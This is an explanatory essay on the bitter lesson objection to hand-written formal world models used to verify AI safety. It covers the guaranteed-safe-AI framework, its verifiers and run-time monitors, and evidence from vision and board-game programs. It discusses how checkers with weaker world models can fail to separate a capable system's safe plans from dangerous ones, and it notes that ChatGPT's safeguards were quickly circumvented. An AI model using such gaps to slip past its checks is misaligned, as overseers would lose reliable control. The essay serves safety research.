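# The bitter lesson objection to hand-engineered formal world models

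## The objection and the kind of model it is aimed at

The bitter lesson objection is an argument against one family of proposals for making AI systems safe. Under these proposals, engineers would write a world model, a description of how an environment changes, including in response to an AI system's actions. The model would be formal, meaning written in a language with exact mathematical meaning, and engineers would then prove that the AI system behaves acceptably in the world it describes. The objection is that people have often tried to build their knowledge of a domain into programs, that programs which learned from data or searched through huge numbers of possibilities overtook those efforts, and that the same will happen to hand-written world models.

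The objection is named after Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error.

### Sutton's essay

Sutton claims that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have been the most effective by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it become more effective than the rest.

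Sutton grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict. In practice they do, because time spent on one is taken from the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and programs full of human knowledge grow complicated in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

The evidence comes from four fields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had worked on encoding human understanding of the game. They took the result badly and objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. Researchers had first used knowledge of the game to avoid search, but that work became irrelevant once programs searched at scale and learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves. In speech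 recognition, some entrants in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them, and deep learning has since moved further towards computation and away from built-in knowledge. In computer vision, early methods searched for edges, generalized cylinders or SIFT features (hand-designed summaries of small image patches). Deep neural networks replaced these methods and kept only convolution and certain invariances as built-in structure.

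Beyond recommending more computation, Sutton argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. He thinks they should build in only the methods by which a program can discover that complexity for itself, chiefly search and learning. A hand-written world model is more or less an account of space, objects and agents, so it is clearly among the things he advises against.

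The essay does not discuss safety or proof. In all four fields, success is measured by performance at a task, such as games won, words recognised or images classified. Sutton also gives no example of built-in knowledge keeping up with general methods, and no rule for predicting where it might. Applying the lesson to safety models takes further steps of argument, and most of the disagreement is about those steps.

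### Guaranteed safe AI

The fullest statement of the proposals comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The seventeen authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, start from a complaint about testing. Testers can find bad behaviour, but they cannot show that none is left. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. For systems that could do great harm the authors want a quantitative guarantee, and they would get it from three parts:

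- a world model;
- a safety specification, which is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable;
- a verifier, a procedure that establishes, with a certificate others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

For example, suppose an AI controller reads the thermometer in a water tank once a minute and switches a heater on or off. The safety specification is that the water always stays below 50 degrees. The world model has two rules: with the heater on, the temperature rises by 0 to 3 degrees over the next minute, and with the heater off, it does not rise. Suppose the controller heats only when the reading is 46 or lower. The verifier can then check both cases. If the reading is 46 or lower, the water is at most 49 degrees a minute later. If the reading is above 46, the heater is off and the water gets no warmer. So if the water is below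 50 at the start of a minute, it is still below 50 at the end, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute.

In the general version, Dalrymple and colleagues define the controller as a policy, a rule that takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The world model is a function m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), which takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system will observe. Returning a set lets the modeller express ignorance, for example by giving a range of "0 to 3 degrees" without saying which values in it are likely. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy with a world model, and the verifier computes or bounds that number. A system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted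 range. The framework allows any method of producing the policy, which can be a neural network of any size that nobody understands.

A world model is needed to settle questions about outcomes, which go beyond the controller's inputs and outputs. The controller's code is enough to establish that it sends "off" whenever the reading is above 46, but not that the water stays below 50, because the code contains nothing about how water responds to heat. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, discusses this point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where she quotes the critic Andrew Dickson on the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run correctly, but no guarantee about the landing.

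A guarantee about outcomes is therefore only as good as the model it is based on. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a correct proof that a policy is safe over n steps justifies a confidence of (1 − ε)^n that it is safe in the real world. Over a thousand steps, that confidence is about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand, and about 90 percent if ε is one in ten thousand.

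### Six levels of world model

A hand-engineered model is one whose structure and rules people wrote, even if they fitted some of its numbers to data. A learned model gets its behaviour mainly from training on data, and is usually a neural network. A formal model can come from a person, a program, or a person correcting a program's draft, so being formal is a separate property.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give if someone managed to build it:

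| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation. |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made. |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly produced with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited. |
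| 4 | Models of real phenomena, with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. |
| 5 | None. The safety specification must hold in every possible world. |

An ordinary learned simulator is at level 1. The paper puts models that engineers write by hand near the top, at "Level 4 or 5", and lists aircraft controllers, self-driving cars, epidemic simulators and particle physics as areas where people already write them. That placement looks too high, because few hand-written models come with a proof that connects them to the laws of physics, and by the scale's wording, a model that experts have only read and approved belongs at level 3.

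Mixed methods fall between the two ends. A language model can write the world model as a probabilistic program, which the paper places at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how closely people audit the result. Another option is to learn from data while keeping many candidate theories, each weighted by how well it fits. This is meant to correct machine learning's known tendency to make confident errors in unfamiliar situations. Doing it exactly takes too much computation, so in practice it would have to be approximated. In the paper, this approach is expected to reach level 2, or level 4 if the model passes further checks.

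The scale matters for the objection because Dalrymple and colleagues, who proposed the framework, concede part of it. They doubt that anyone can write an accurate enough model entirely by hand for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and they turn to machine learning or some other automatic method instead. Skalse writes more bluntly in a forum post introducing the paper that the world model "would likely have to be AI-generated". One system can also mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of the people around it. So the objection, taken as an attack on hand-engineering, applies much more strongly to some versions of guaranteed safe AI than to others.

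### Sound, precise, vacuous, adequate

The usual first reply to the objection is that a safety model does not have to be very accurate. The tank example illustrates this reply if we assume that the real heater warms the water by 1 to 2 degrees a minute.

The model with the range 0 to 3 is sound because it allows for everything the real tank can do, so whatever the verifier proves safe in the model is safe in reality. It is not very precise, because it also allows for things the tank never does, such as a rise of 3 degrees. A sound but imprecise model is an overapproximation. With the precise range of 1 to 2 degrees, the verifier could approve heating at any reading below 48, but with the wider range the controller has to stop heating at a lower reading.

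Ammann's reply to the critics depends on this distinction. She gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will be less than 50. Such a prediction can be true without being exact, and many safety claims require only that the upper limit be true. The model also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, unlike a model that predicts one exact course of events.

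The modeller can go wrong in two ways. If the modeller had written that the heater adds at most 1 degree a minute, the verifier would approve a controller that heats at 48.5, and the real water could reach 50.5. The proof would contain no mistake, but the guarantee would be false because the model is unsound. If the modeller had instead been cautious and allowed for a rise of up to 40 degrees a minute, the model would be sound, but no controller that ever heats water already at 10 degrees or more could pass. The guarantee would then be true but vacuous, because a heater that stays off at those temperatures is of no use to anyone.

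Both sides of the debate worry about vacuity. In the discussion under Skalse's post, a participant defending the framework wrote that it was most likely to fail through paralysis ("AI system does nothing"), but thought that some valuable jobs would escape this, such as having robots install solar panels without harming animals or damaging buildings. Critics are less hopeful. Under Ammann's post, a commenter who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper began called the claim that sound models can avoid vacuity "risible". Another asked how one would overapproximate human psychology. The 2024 paper offers a partial answer, which is to list a set of possible behaviours for each person and have the verifier check the policy against every one. This keeps the model readable, and sound if the set is wide enough. The commenter's question remains, however, because a set that wide might rule out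 every useful policy.

A model is adequate if it is good enough for one safety claim in one stated domain. The range 0 to 3 is adequate for the claim that the water stays below 50, but not for the claim that it reaches 40 within the hour, since under the model the heater might add nothing. The range is also adequate only for a full tank. A half-empty tank would heat about twice as fast, by up to 4 degrees a minute, and the controller that passed would let the water reach 50. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also want a run-time monitor, which checks during operation whether observations still fit the model and triggers a fallback when they do not. In the tank, a rise of 4 degrees in a minute would make the monitor cut the power.

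### Models for acting and models for checking

A system can use a world model to decide what to do, by predicting the results of several possible actions and picking the one with the best predicted result. Someone can also use a world model to check a decision the system has already made, by asking whether anything the model allows for would break the specification. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) lists planning, control, learning from imagined experience and evaluation among the uses of such models, and warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish their safety.

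The tank shows how acting and checking can favour different models. If the controller has to get the water to 45 degrees by breakfast, it is most useful to know that the heater adds about 1.5 degrees a minute, and the range of 0 to 3 is a poor guide. For the check, the figure of 1.5 is unsound because the water warms by more in some minutes, so the range is the better model. An error in a model for acting usually makes the controller perform worse. In a model for checking, the effect depends on the direction of the error. Too narrow a range makes the check less safe, and too wide a range makes it less useful.

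Learned world models have mostly been developed to help systems act, rather than for assurance. A 2026 post from the University of York on world models and safe autonomy describes them as highly effective at finding statistical regularities and supporting plans, but notes that operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints often stay outside the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, start from the premise that every interactive system needs a model of its world to act well. They add that assurance requires this model to be accurate, and that, from the viewpoint of dependability engineering, nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by a machine-learned perception system. Some researchers want one model to serve both purposes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents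 continually refine a predictive model while building a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can use.

Another argument for writing the checking model by hand, even when the policy is learned, is that the model may be simpler than the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are less complex than a policy that plays chess well. In their view, whether a readable world model is easier to get than a readable policy is an empirical question to be settled separately for each domain.

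### The objection in three premises

Sutton's essay and the doubts of the framework's critics combine into one argument:

1. Learned models overtake hand-built ones wherever data and computation suffice.
2. Modelling the world for safety is such a field.
3. A checker that models the world worse than the system it checks cannot tell that system's safe plans from its unsafe ones.

So hand-built models give guarantees that are either false or vacuous.

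The last step starts from premises 1 and 2, which imply that a capable AI system will eventually have a better understanding of its surroundings than any hand-built model provides. Two of its plans, one safe and one dangerous, may then look the same in the hand-built model. The verifier relies only on that model, so it must accept both or reject both. If it accepts both, the guarantee is false. If it rejects both, the system loses a safe plan, and if most useful plans look the same as a dangerous one in the model, the system can do almost nothing.

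Premise 3 comes from a forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The example there is an AI system that writes code, some of which might exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A world model that cannot tell such exploits from harmless code will block all code. The critic argued that telling them apart probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system itself has. The reply was that the model only has to predict the variables that matter to the specification.

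Premise 3 does not hold in every case. The tank controller could be a network that predicts the temperature to a hundredth of a degree, and the two-line model would still be enough to check it, because no dangerous behavior would look the same in that model as "heat only at 46 or below". The objection needs the premise to hold in open-ended domains, where advanced AI systems would do most of their work and where an action can lead to harm through almost anything. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest some grounds for optimism even there, since an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would be a sign that accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside a neural network, in a form that nobody can read or prove anything about, which is roughly what the objection predicts.

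The history of computer vision, board games, robotics and weather forecasting tests premise 1, that learning overtakes hand-building. Weather forecasting is the closest case to formal world models, because the hand-written programs that networks now compete with are themselves models of the physical world. Premise 2 is most doubtful for models of people and societies, where it is unclear whether enough data exist. Large hand-built models, such as the common-sense database Cyc, climate models and the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, show how much effort the alternative to learning takes.

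Aircraft collision avoidance tests premise 3, because engineers checked a complicated system against a simple model. Two cases from driving also test it: a hand-written rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and the explicit safety rules that companies keep alongside networks trained as a whole from sensor input to steering. A British research programme, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was shaped by the objection and tests premises 2 and 3 in practice. The dispute over whether Sutton's lesson applies to evidence of safety, or only to performance, concerns premise 3 alone. Formal models written by AI systems don't challenge any of the three premises, but they could undermine the conclusion, because a model that a machine wrote and a person can read is formal without being hand-built.

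## Computer vision: learned features replace designed ones

Computer vision has an unusually clear record of learned methods overtaking designed ones, because researchers scored both kinds in the same annual contest from 2010 to 2017.

### The designed pipeline

Before 2012, a program that recognised objects usually had two parts. The first used rules that researchers had designed to turn the image into a list of numbers, called features. Only the second part, a classifier, learned from data, using labelled examples to learn which features went with which object.

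Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, describes the best-known features, SIFT. The program begins by looking for points that stand out at some scale. It blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts each version from the next:

D(x, y, σ) = L(x, y, kσ) − L(x, y, σ)

L is the image blurred by an amount σ, and k is a fixed step. A point becomes a candidate if its value of D is higher, or lower, than that of all 26 neighbours, eight at the same scale and nine each at the next finer and next coarser scales. The program then refines the position of each candidate and drops the unstable ones. Next it finds the main direction in which brightness changes around the point and measures everything relative to that direction, so that rotating the image doesn't affect the measurements. Finally it summarises the nearby brightness changes in a form that tolerates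 some distortion. An image of 500 by 500 pixels gives about 2,000 such features. To find a known object, Lowe's program looked for at least three features that matched the object and gave consistent values for its position, size and orientation.

A second design, HOG, was built to detect pedestrians. In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs divided the image into a grid, counted how many edges in each cell ran in each direction, and evened out the contrast between neighbouring cells. A simple classifier then used the counts to decide whether the image contained a person. On an existing pedestrian database, it separated images with people from those without almost perfectly.

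Some of this was based on theory. Lowe cites proofs that, under reasonable assumptions, only one kind of blur is suitable for comparing scales. But many of the details came from experiments. Lowe chose how many scales to use by altering 32 test images and counting how many points the program found again, and Dalal and Triggs tested how much each stage of their method contributed.

### The 2012 result

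The contest used part of ImageNet, a collection of hand-labelled images. Entrants trained on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. For each test image a program could name five categories, and it made an error if the right one was not among them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) gives the results up to 2014, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later ones.

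| Year | Winner | Features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | designed | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | designed | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision | learned | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | learned | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | learned | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | learned | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | learned | 2.25% |

The 2012 winner, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, was a neural network with 60 million parameters that learned its own features from raw colour values. The runner-up used designed features and had an error of 26.2 percent, about the same as the previous year's winner. This lack of improvement looks like the plateau Sutton describes, where built-in knowledge helps at first and then stops helping.

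Most entrants switched to neural networks within a year. Designed features lasted slightly longer in object detection, where a program also has to locate each object. The 2013 detection winner still relied on designed colour features and used a neural network only to rescore its results. By 2014 almost all teams used networks, and the best detection score had nearly doubled. On the classification task, a trained person has an error rate of about 5 percent. ResNet achieved a lower rate in 2015, and the organisers retired the task after 2017.

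### Transformers remove more of the structure

The networks that won these contests still had some knowledge about images built in. They were convolutional, meaning they slid the same small grid of weights across the whole picture. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

Soon after Sutton published his essay, researchers dropped much of this structure too. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) cut each image into square patches and fed them to a transformer, a type of network developed for text. In this vision transformer, any patch can affect any other from the first layer on, and the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Convolution still helped when data were scarce. Trained on the ImageNet contest data alone, the vision transformer was a few percentage points less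 accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. Trained on 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat them.

A more recent example is DINOv3, a vision transformer with almost 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2025. Meta trained it on about 1.7 billion images without human labels. Other researchers can leave the network unchanged, train a small component on top of it, and match or beat specialised systems on tasks such as detection.

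### Brooks: the human work moved elsewhere

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that it was wrong, using image labelling as his main example. People had designed convolution so that a network would not have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought that making the network learn this would be pedantic and would raise training costs by many orders of magnitude. People also designed the rest of the network and the training procedure, and they supplied the labels. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems manage without human knowledge, because the knowledge has only moved elsewhere. He would judge a method by its total cost, including human ingenuity, electricity and the price of computers.

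He also points to knowledge that networks lacked. One autonomous-driving network read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in any light.

Vision transformers and DINOv3 have weakened the first part of this reply. As Brooks expected, transformers needed far more data to learn what convolution had provided, but large companies could collect that much and the results were better. Labels turned out to be less necessary than they looked in 2019. People still design the networks, and DINOv3 selected its training images carefully, partly by searching for images similar to those in existing datasets. But transformers also work on text, so their design contains little knowledge about vision. Sutton's claim is about domain knowledge, and Brooks's examples are partly about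 general engineering skill, which Sutton never said researchers could do without.

Brooks's point about total cost is stronger. Michael Nielsen, in his notes on Sutton's essay, complains that its "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and suspects that mixtures of knowledge and computation are often best in the meantime. Brooks may well be right for someone who has to build a system this year. But nothing in his reply suggests that SIFT or HOG would have won if researchers had counted the costs differently. A commenter under his post, who thought both Sutton and Brooks were right, described the remaining problem as how to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones.

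### Cranmer: symmetries

In *The Bittersweet Lesson* (2025), Kyle Cranmer, a physicist who uses machine learning in research, discusses Sutton's advice against building in knowledge of symmetry. A problem has a symmetry if changing the input in some way, such as rotating a molecule, leaves the answer the same or alters it in a known way. Convolution builds in this kind of symmetry for shifts of an image.

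Cranmer had earlier argued for building in known symmetries, in a remark that Nielsen quotes. Some problems in lattice field theory, which describes particles and forces on a grid of points, are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once the network has to respect these symmetries. Without them, Cranmer suggests, learning might take exponentially more data and computation. If so, general methods might never catch up on these problems, even in the long run. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and added that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

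Evidence from other sciences is mixed. Breso-Pla, Greif and colleagues found that a particle-physics network with built-in symmetries did about as well on three difficult tasks as one that had learned the structure of the data through large-scale training. *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, a blog post by chaitjo, explains why ordinary transformers can outperform networks with built-in symmetries at generating molecules. Transformers run so efficiently on current chips that they can complete many more rounds of training on the same budget, and with enough training they learn to respect the symmetries approximately.

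Cranmer's argument therefore limits Sutton's claim only where data or computation is scarce. Built-in and learned symmetries also differ in a way that matters more for safety than for performance. A symmetry that designers build exactly into a network holds for every possible input, so a proof can use it, whereas one that the network learns from data holds only approximately, and someone has to measure the error.

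### Nobody could define a pedestrian

Rezende's remark helps to explain why learned features replaced designed ones so completely in vision. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and nobody has ever defined which such lists show a pedestrian. A definition would have to include people wearing raincoats, carrying ladders or half hidden by a parked van, and exclude statues and posters. Researchers can recognise pedestrians, but they cannot express that knowledge in terms of pixels.

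The designed methods also lacked a definition of the objects they detected. HOG labelled part of an image a pedestrian if its score passed a threshold, and the weights used to compute the score were learned from labelled examples. One could have proved that the program computed the score correctly, but not that a high score meant a person was there. Engineers lost features they could understand when neural networks replaced these methods, but the older methods had never guaranteed correct detections.

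The vision precedent is strong evidence for the objection's first premise if "hand-built" means rules of thumb for recognising things, but weak evidence that learned models will displace formal world models, because the vision methods being compared did not include a formal model. SIFT makes no definite claim about the world that anyone could test or derive consequences from, unlike the two rules for the water tank, which specify how fast water heats up.

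A proponent of the objection could reply that a safety model for the open world will contain many things like pedestrians. A rule that a robot must not hit people is of little use unless something connects "people" to what the robot's camera records. That is a fair point, and proofs about vision networks have so far not supplied this connection.

### What can be proved about vision networks

The property that researchers most often prove is that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer. Suppose the network labels an image x correctly. The verifier tries to show that it gives the same label to every image x′ for which

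|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

If ε is 2/255, each colour value may change by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Far too many images fall within this range to test one by one, so the leading tools calculate bounds on what each layer of the network can produce. The bounds are overapproximations, like the wide temperature range in the tank model. If they are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into cases and calculates tighter bounds for each.

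*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well the best tools could prove properties of neural networks. The largest network was VGG-16, a design that finished close behind the winner of the 2014 ImageNet contest. It has 138 million parameters, about one-fiftieth as many as DINOv3. The leading tool proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed a single pixel to change and others every pixel. The two transformers in the vision-transformer benchmark had at most 76,000 parameters and classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. For a small object detector, the best tool proved 66 of 72 properties. For three networks that read traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the best one found counterexamples to 36 of them.

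Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify more than 95 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. The competition included some of the best networks trained for verification. One of them classified 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness at ε = 2/255 for 66 percent. At 8/255, the corresponding network classified 57 percent correctly and was provably robust on 35 percent.

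Even complete success on these benchmarks would not be a proof about pedestrians. Each proof covers only images very close to one test image, which a person labelled. A new pedestrian in front of the camera will differ from every test image by far more than two steps per pixel. One benchmark comes closer to real conditions by testing whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

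Another benchmark has a specification that an engineer might actually want, that a network should correctly judge the distance to the car ahead. To express this formally, its designers added a second neural network that generates a picture of a car from its distance and four other numbers. The first network estimates the distance from that picture, and the tools check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 cases, proving eight and refuting twelve. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce. The generator is in effect a learned world model, at level 1 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, and nobody has proved that it can produce every image a real camera might capture.

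Engineers can avoid the problem by giving the formal model the detector's output, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", and assuming a limit on how often the detector is wrong. They then handle perception errors through testing, as developers of self-driving cars do with many of them. The tank model similarly assumed that its thermometer readings were correct. But a thermometer's maker can state its largest error over a given temperature range, while a pedestrian detector's maker can only report how often it failed on test images.

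## Board games: playing with given rules and with learned ones

Board games test the objection more directly than vision does, because the rules of every game are a formal world model. In chess, they determine which moves are legal in a position, which position follows from each move, when the game is over and who has won. To play well, a program also needs a way to estimate who is likely to win from a position and a way to choose moves. Programmers can write any of these parts by hand or have the program learn it, and the best-known programs differ in which parts they learn.

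| Program | Rules | Judgement of positions | Choice of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | hand-written | hand-written | hand-written search |
| AlphaGo (2016) | hand-written | learned | general search guided by a learned network |
| AlphaZero (2017) | hand-written | learned | general search guided by a learned network |
| MuZero (2019) | learned | learned | general search guided by a learned network |
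| Stockfish 19 (2026) | hand-written | learned | hand-written search |

The rules of the game are the program's world model, and its way of choosing moves is its policy. AlphaZero, one of the most famous successes of learning, therefore combined a learned policy with a world model that people wrote.

### Hand-written judgement

IBM's Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, searched about 200 million positions a second. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), attribute the win partly to this search and partly to a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The evaluation function had about 8,000 features, such as whether a rook stood on the seventh rank, and most were tuned by hand. Deep Blue therefore contained a great deal of human knowledge about chess, although Sutton presents the match as a victory for search over such knowledge.

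Chess programs kept this design for another twenty years. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it worked in Stockfish, an open-source program that won the main computer championship in 2016. Stockfish scored a position s with a weighted sum:

v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ is a feature that people chose, such as king safety or pawn structure, and each w is its weight. Developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

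Stockfish chose moves by looking ahead with alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot affect the decision. For example, if the program finds that a move by White lets Black capture the queen for nothing, and White has a safer alternative, it can drop that move without examining Black's other replies. Stockfish also used many shortcuts specific to chess, some of which could occasionally discard a good line.

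### AlphaZero: learned judgement, given rules

Google's AI company DeepMind kept the first part and changed the second and third. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its program AlphaGo combined several neural networks with tree search to beat expert Go players. AlphaZero simplified this to a single network. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move and a value, which is the expected result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

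AlphaZero then searches in repeated rounds:

1. Start at the current position, where the network has given each legal move a probability.
2. Pick a move that has done well so far or that the search has seldom tried. The rules program works out the resulting position. Keep going in this way until the search reaches a new position.
3. Run the network on the new position to get its value and move probabilities. If the game is over there, take the result from the rules instead.
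4. Carry the value back along the line of moves, updating the average result and the number of visits for each one.

After 800 rounds, in the setting DeepMind used for training, the program plays a move that it has visited often. The choice in step 2 goes to the move a with the highest score

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average result so far, P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to all moves together, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the search has visited one move 15 times, with an average result of 0.2 and a probability of 0.7, and another move once, with an average of 0.1 and a probability of 0.3. The scores are about 0.42 and 0.85, so the search tries the neglected move next.

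AlphaZero learned only from games against itself. The network started with random weights. After each game the rules program supplied the result z, and DeepMind adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing. The first part brings the predicted value v closer to the actual result. The second brings the move probabilities p closer to π, the search's preferences among the moves. The search improves on the network's first guess, the network learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from a better guess.

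AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Against Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), it won 90 games, drew two and lost eight. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better lines to examine.

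This supports Sutton much better than Deep Blue does. A general method that its designers had first developed for Go outperformed decades of human chess strategy. Its generality had limits. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. But the designers gave AlphaZero only the rules of each game and no strategy. AlphaZero used the rules throughout its search to find the legal moves, compute the next position and recognise the end of the game.

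### MuZero: planning without the rulebook

DeepMind's next program removed the rules from the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced them with three learned functions:

- The representation function, s⁰ = h(observations), turns recent boards or screen images into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
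- The dynamics function, (r, s′) = g(s, a), takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, (p, v) = f(s), takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value.

MuZero's search follows nearly the same steps as AlphaZero's. It converts the current board into a hidden state once, at the start. Where AlphaZero uses the rules program to compute the next position, MuZero applies g to get another hidden state. The search has a list of legal moves only for the current board and no signal that the game has ended, so the network has to learn to give low probabilities to moves that never occur and to keep predicting the same result once a game is over.

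DeepMind trained the functions on stretches of recorded play, running the model forward five steps and feeding it the actions the program had taken. At each step, training reduced the error in the predicted reward, value and move probabilities. In a board game, the reward is zero until the end, when it is the game's result.

In Go, MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero, although it used a smaller network for each position. In chess and shogi it matched AlphaZero. DeepMind also tested whether the learned model would fail in longer searches, where errors can build up further. In Go, MuZero played as well with the learned model as with the exact rules, even at ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than the searches in training.

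The learned model also worked on 57 Atari video games, where the program saw only the screen. MuZero's median score was 2,041 percent of a human tester's, compared with 1,921 percent for R2D2, the previous best program, which had no world model. It outscored R2D2 in 42 games. A version designed to learn from less play reached a median of 731 percent after 200 million frames per game, while the best earlier program reached 431 percent. But searching further ahead helped much less than in Go, and the benefit levelled off around 100 rounds of search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the model was less accurate for Atari.

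This result is stronger evidence for the objection's first premise than AlphaZero's. A learned world model did as well as a perfect hand-written one in the games where the hand-written one should have had the greatest advantage. It also followed Sutton's advice more closely, since the search no longer used the designers' rules for how pieces move. But the comparison measured only how well the programs played.

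### What nobody can read in MuZero's model

MuZero's training does not require the hidden state to record the position of every piece. If two positions lead to the same rewards, values and move probabilities, the model can represent them identically. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent because it predicts the same total reward as the real game, whatever else it leaves out. For example, the hidden state need not contain the number of pawns, except as far as that number affects who wins and which moves to choose, so it may not be enough to prove that White always keeps at least three pawns.

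Even basic rules are hard to recover from MuZero's learned model. If an auditor wants to know whether White may castle in a certain position, AlphaZero's rules program returns yes or no, but MuZero only gives castling a probability. A very low probability could mean that castling is illegal or that it is a bad move. The dynamics function can't be used to tell which, because it produces a next state for illegal moves too.

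In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined what MuZero's hidden states represent. They trained small MuZero models on 9 by 9 Go, on Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, and on three Atari games. With each model they trained a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. In the board games, the decoded positions were mostly right for a few moves ahead and became blurred further on. The Atari pictures were worse, and small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout often disappeared.

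In one Gomoku search, the model placed a stone on an occupied point. In another line, it continued the game after Black had won, and White also completed five in a row. The model's value estimates still correctly favoured Black. Guei and colleagues found that averaging many estimates during the search partly cancels their errors, or at least keeps them within limits, which helps explain why the programs play well with a faulty model. Longer searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but thousands of rounds of search made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

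A decoder cannot replace an audit, because it is also a learned network. If the decoded board is blurred, the fault may be in the hidden state or in the decoder. Even if the board is clear, the model may still apply the rules incorrectly in the next position.

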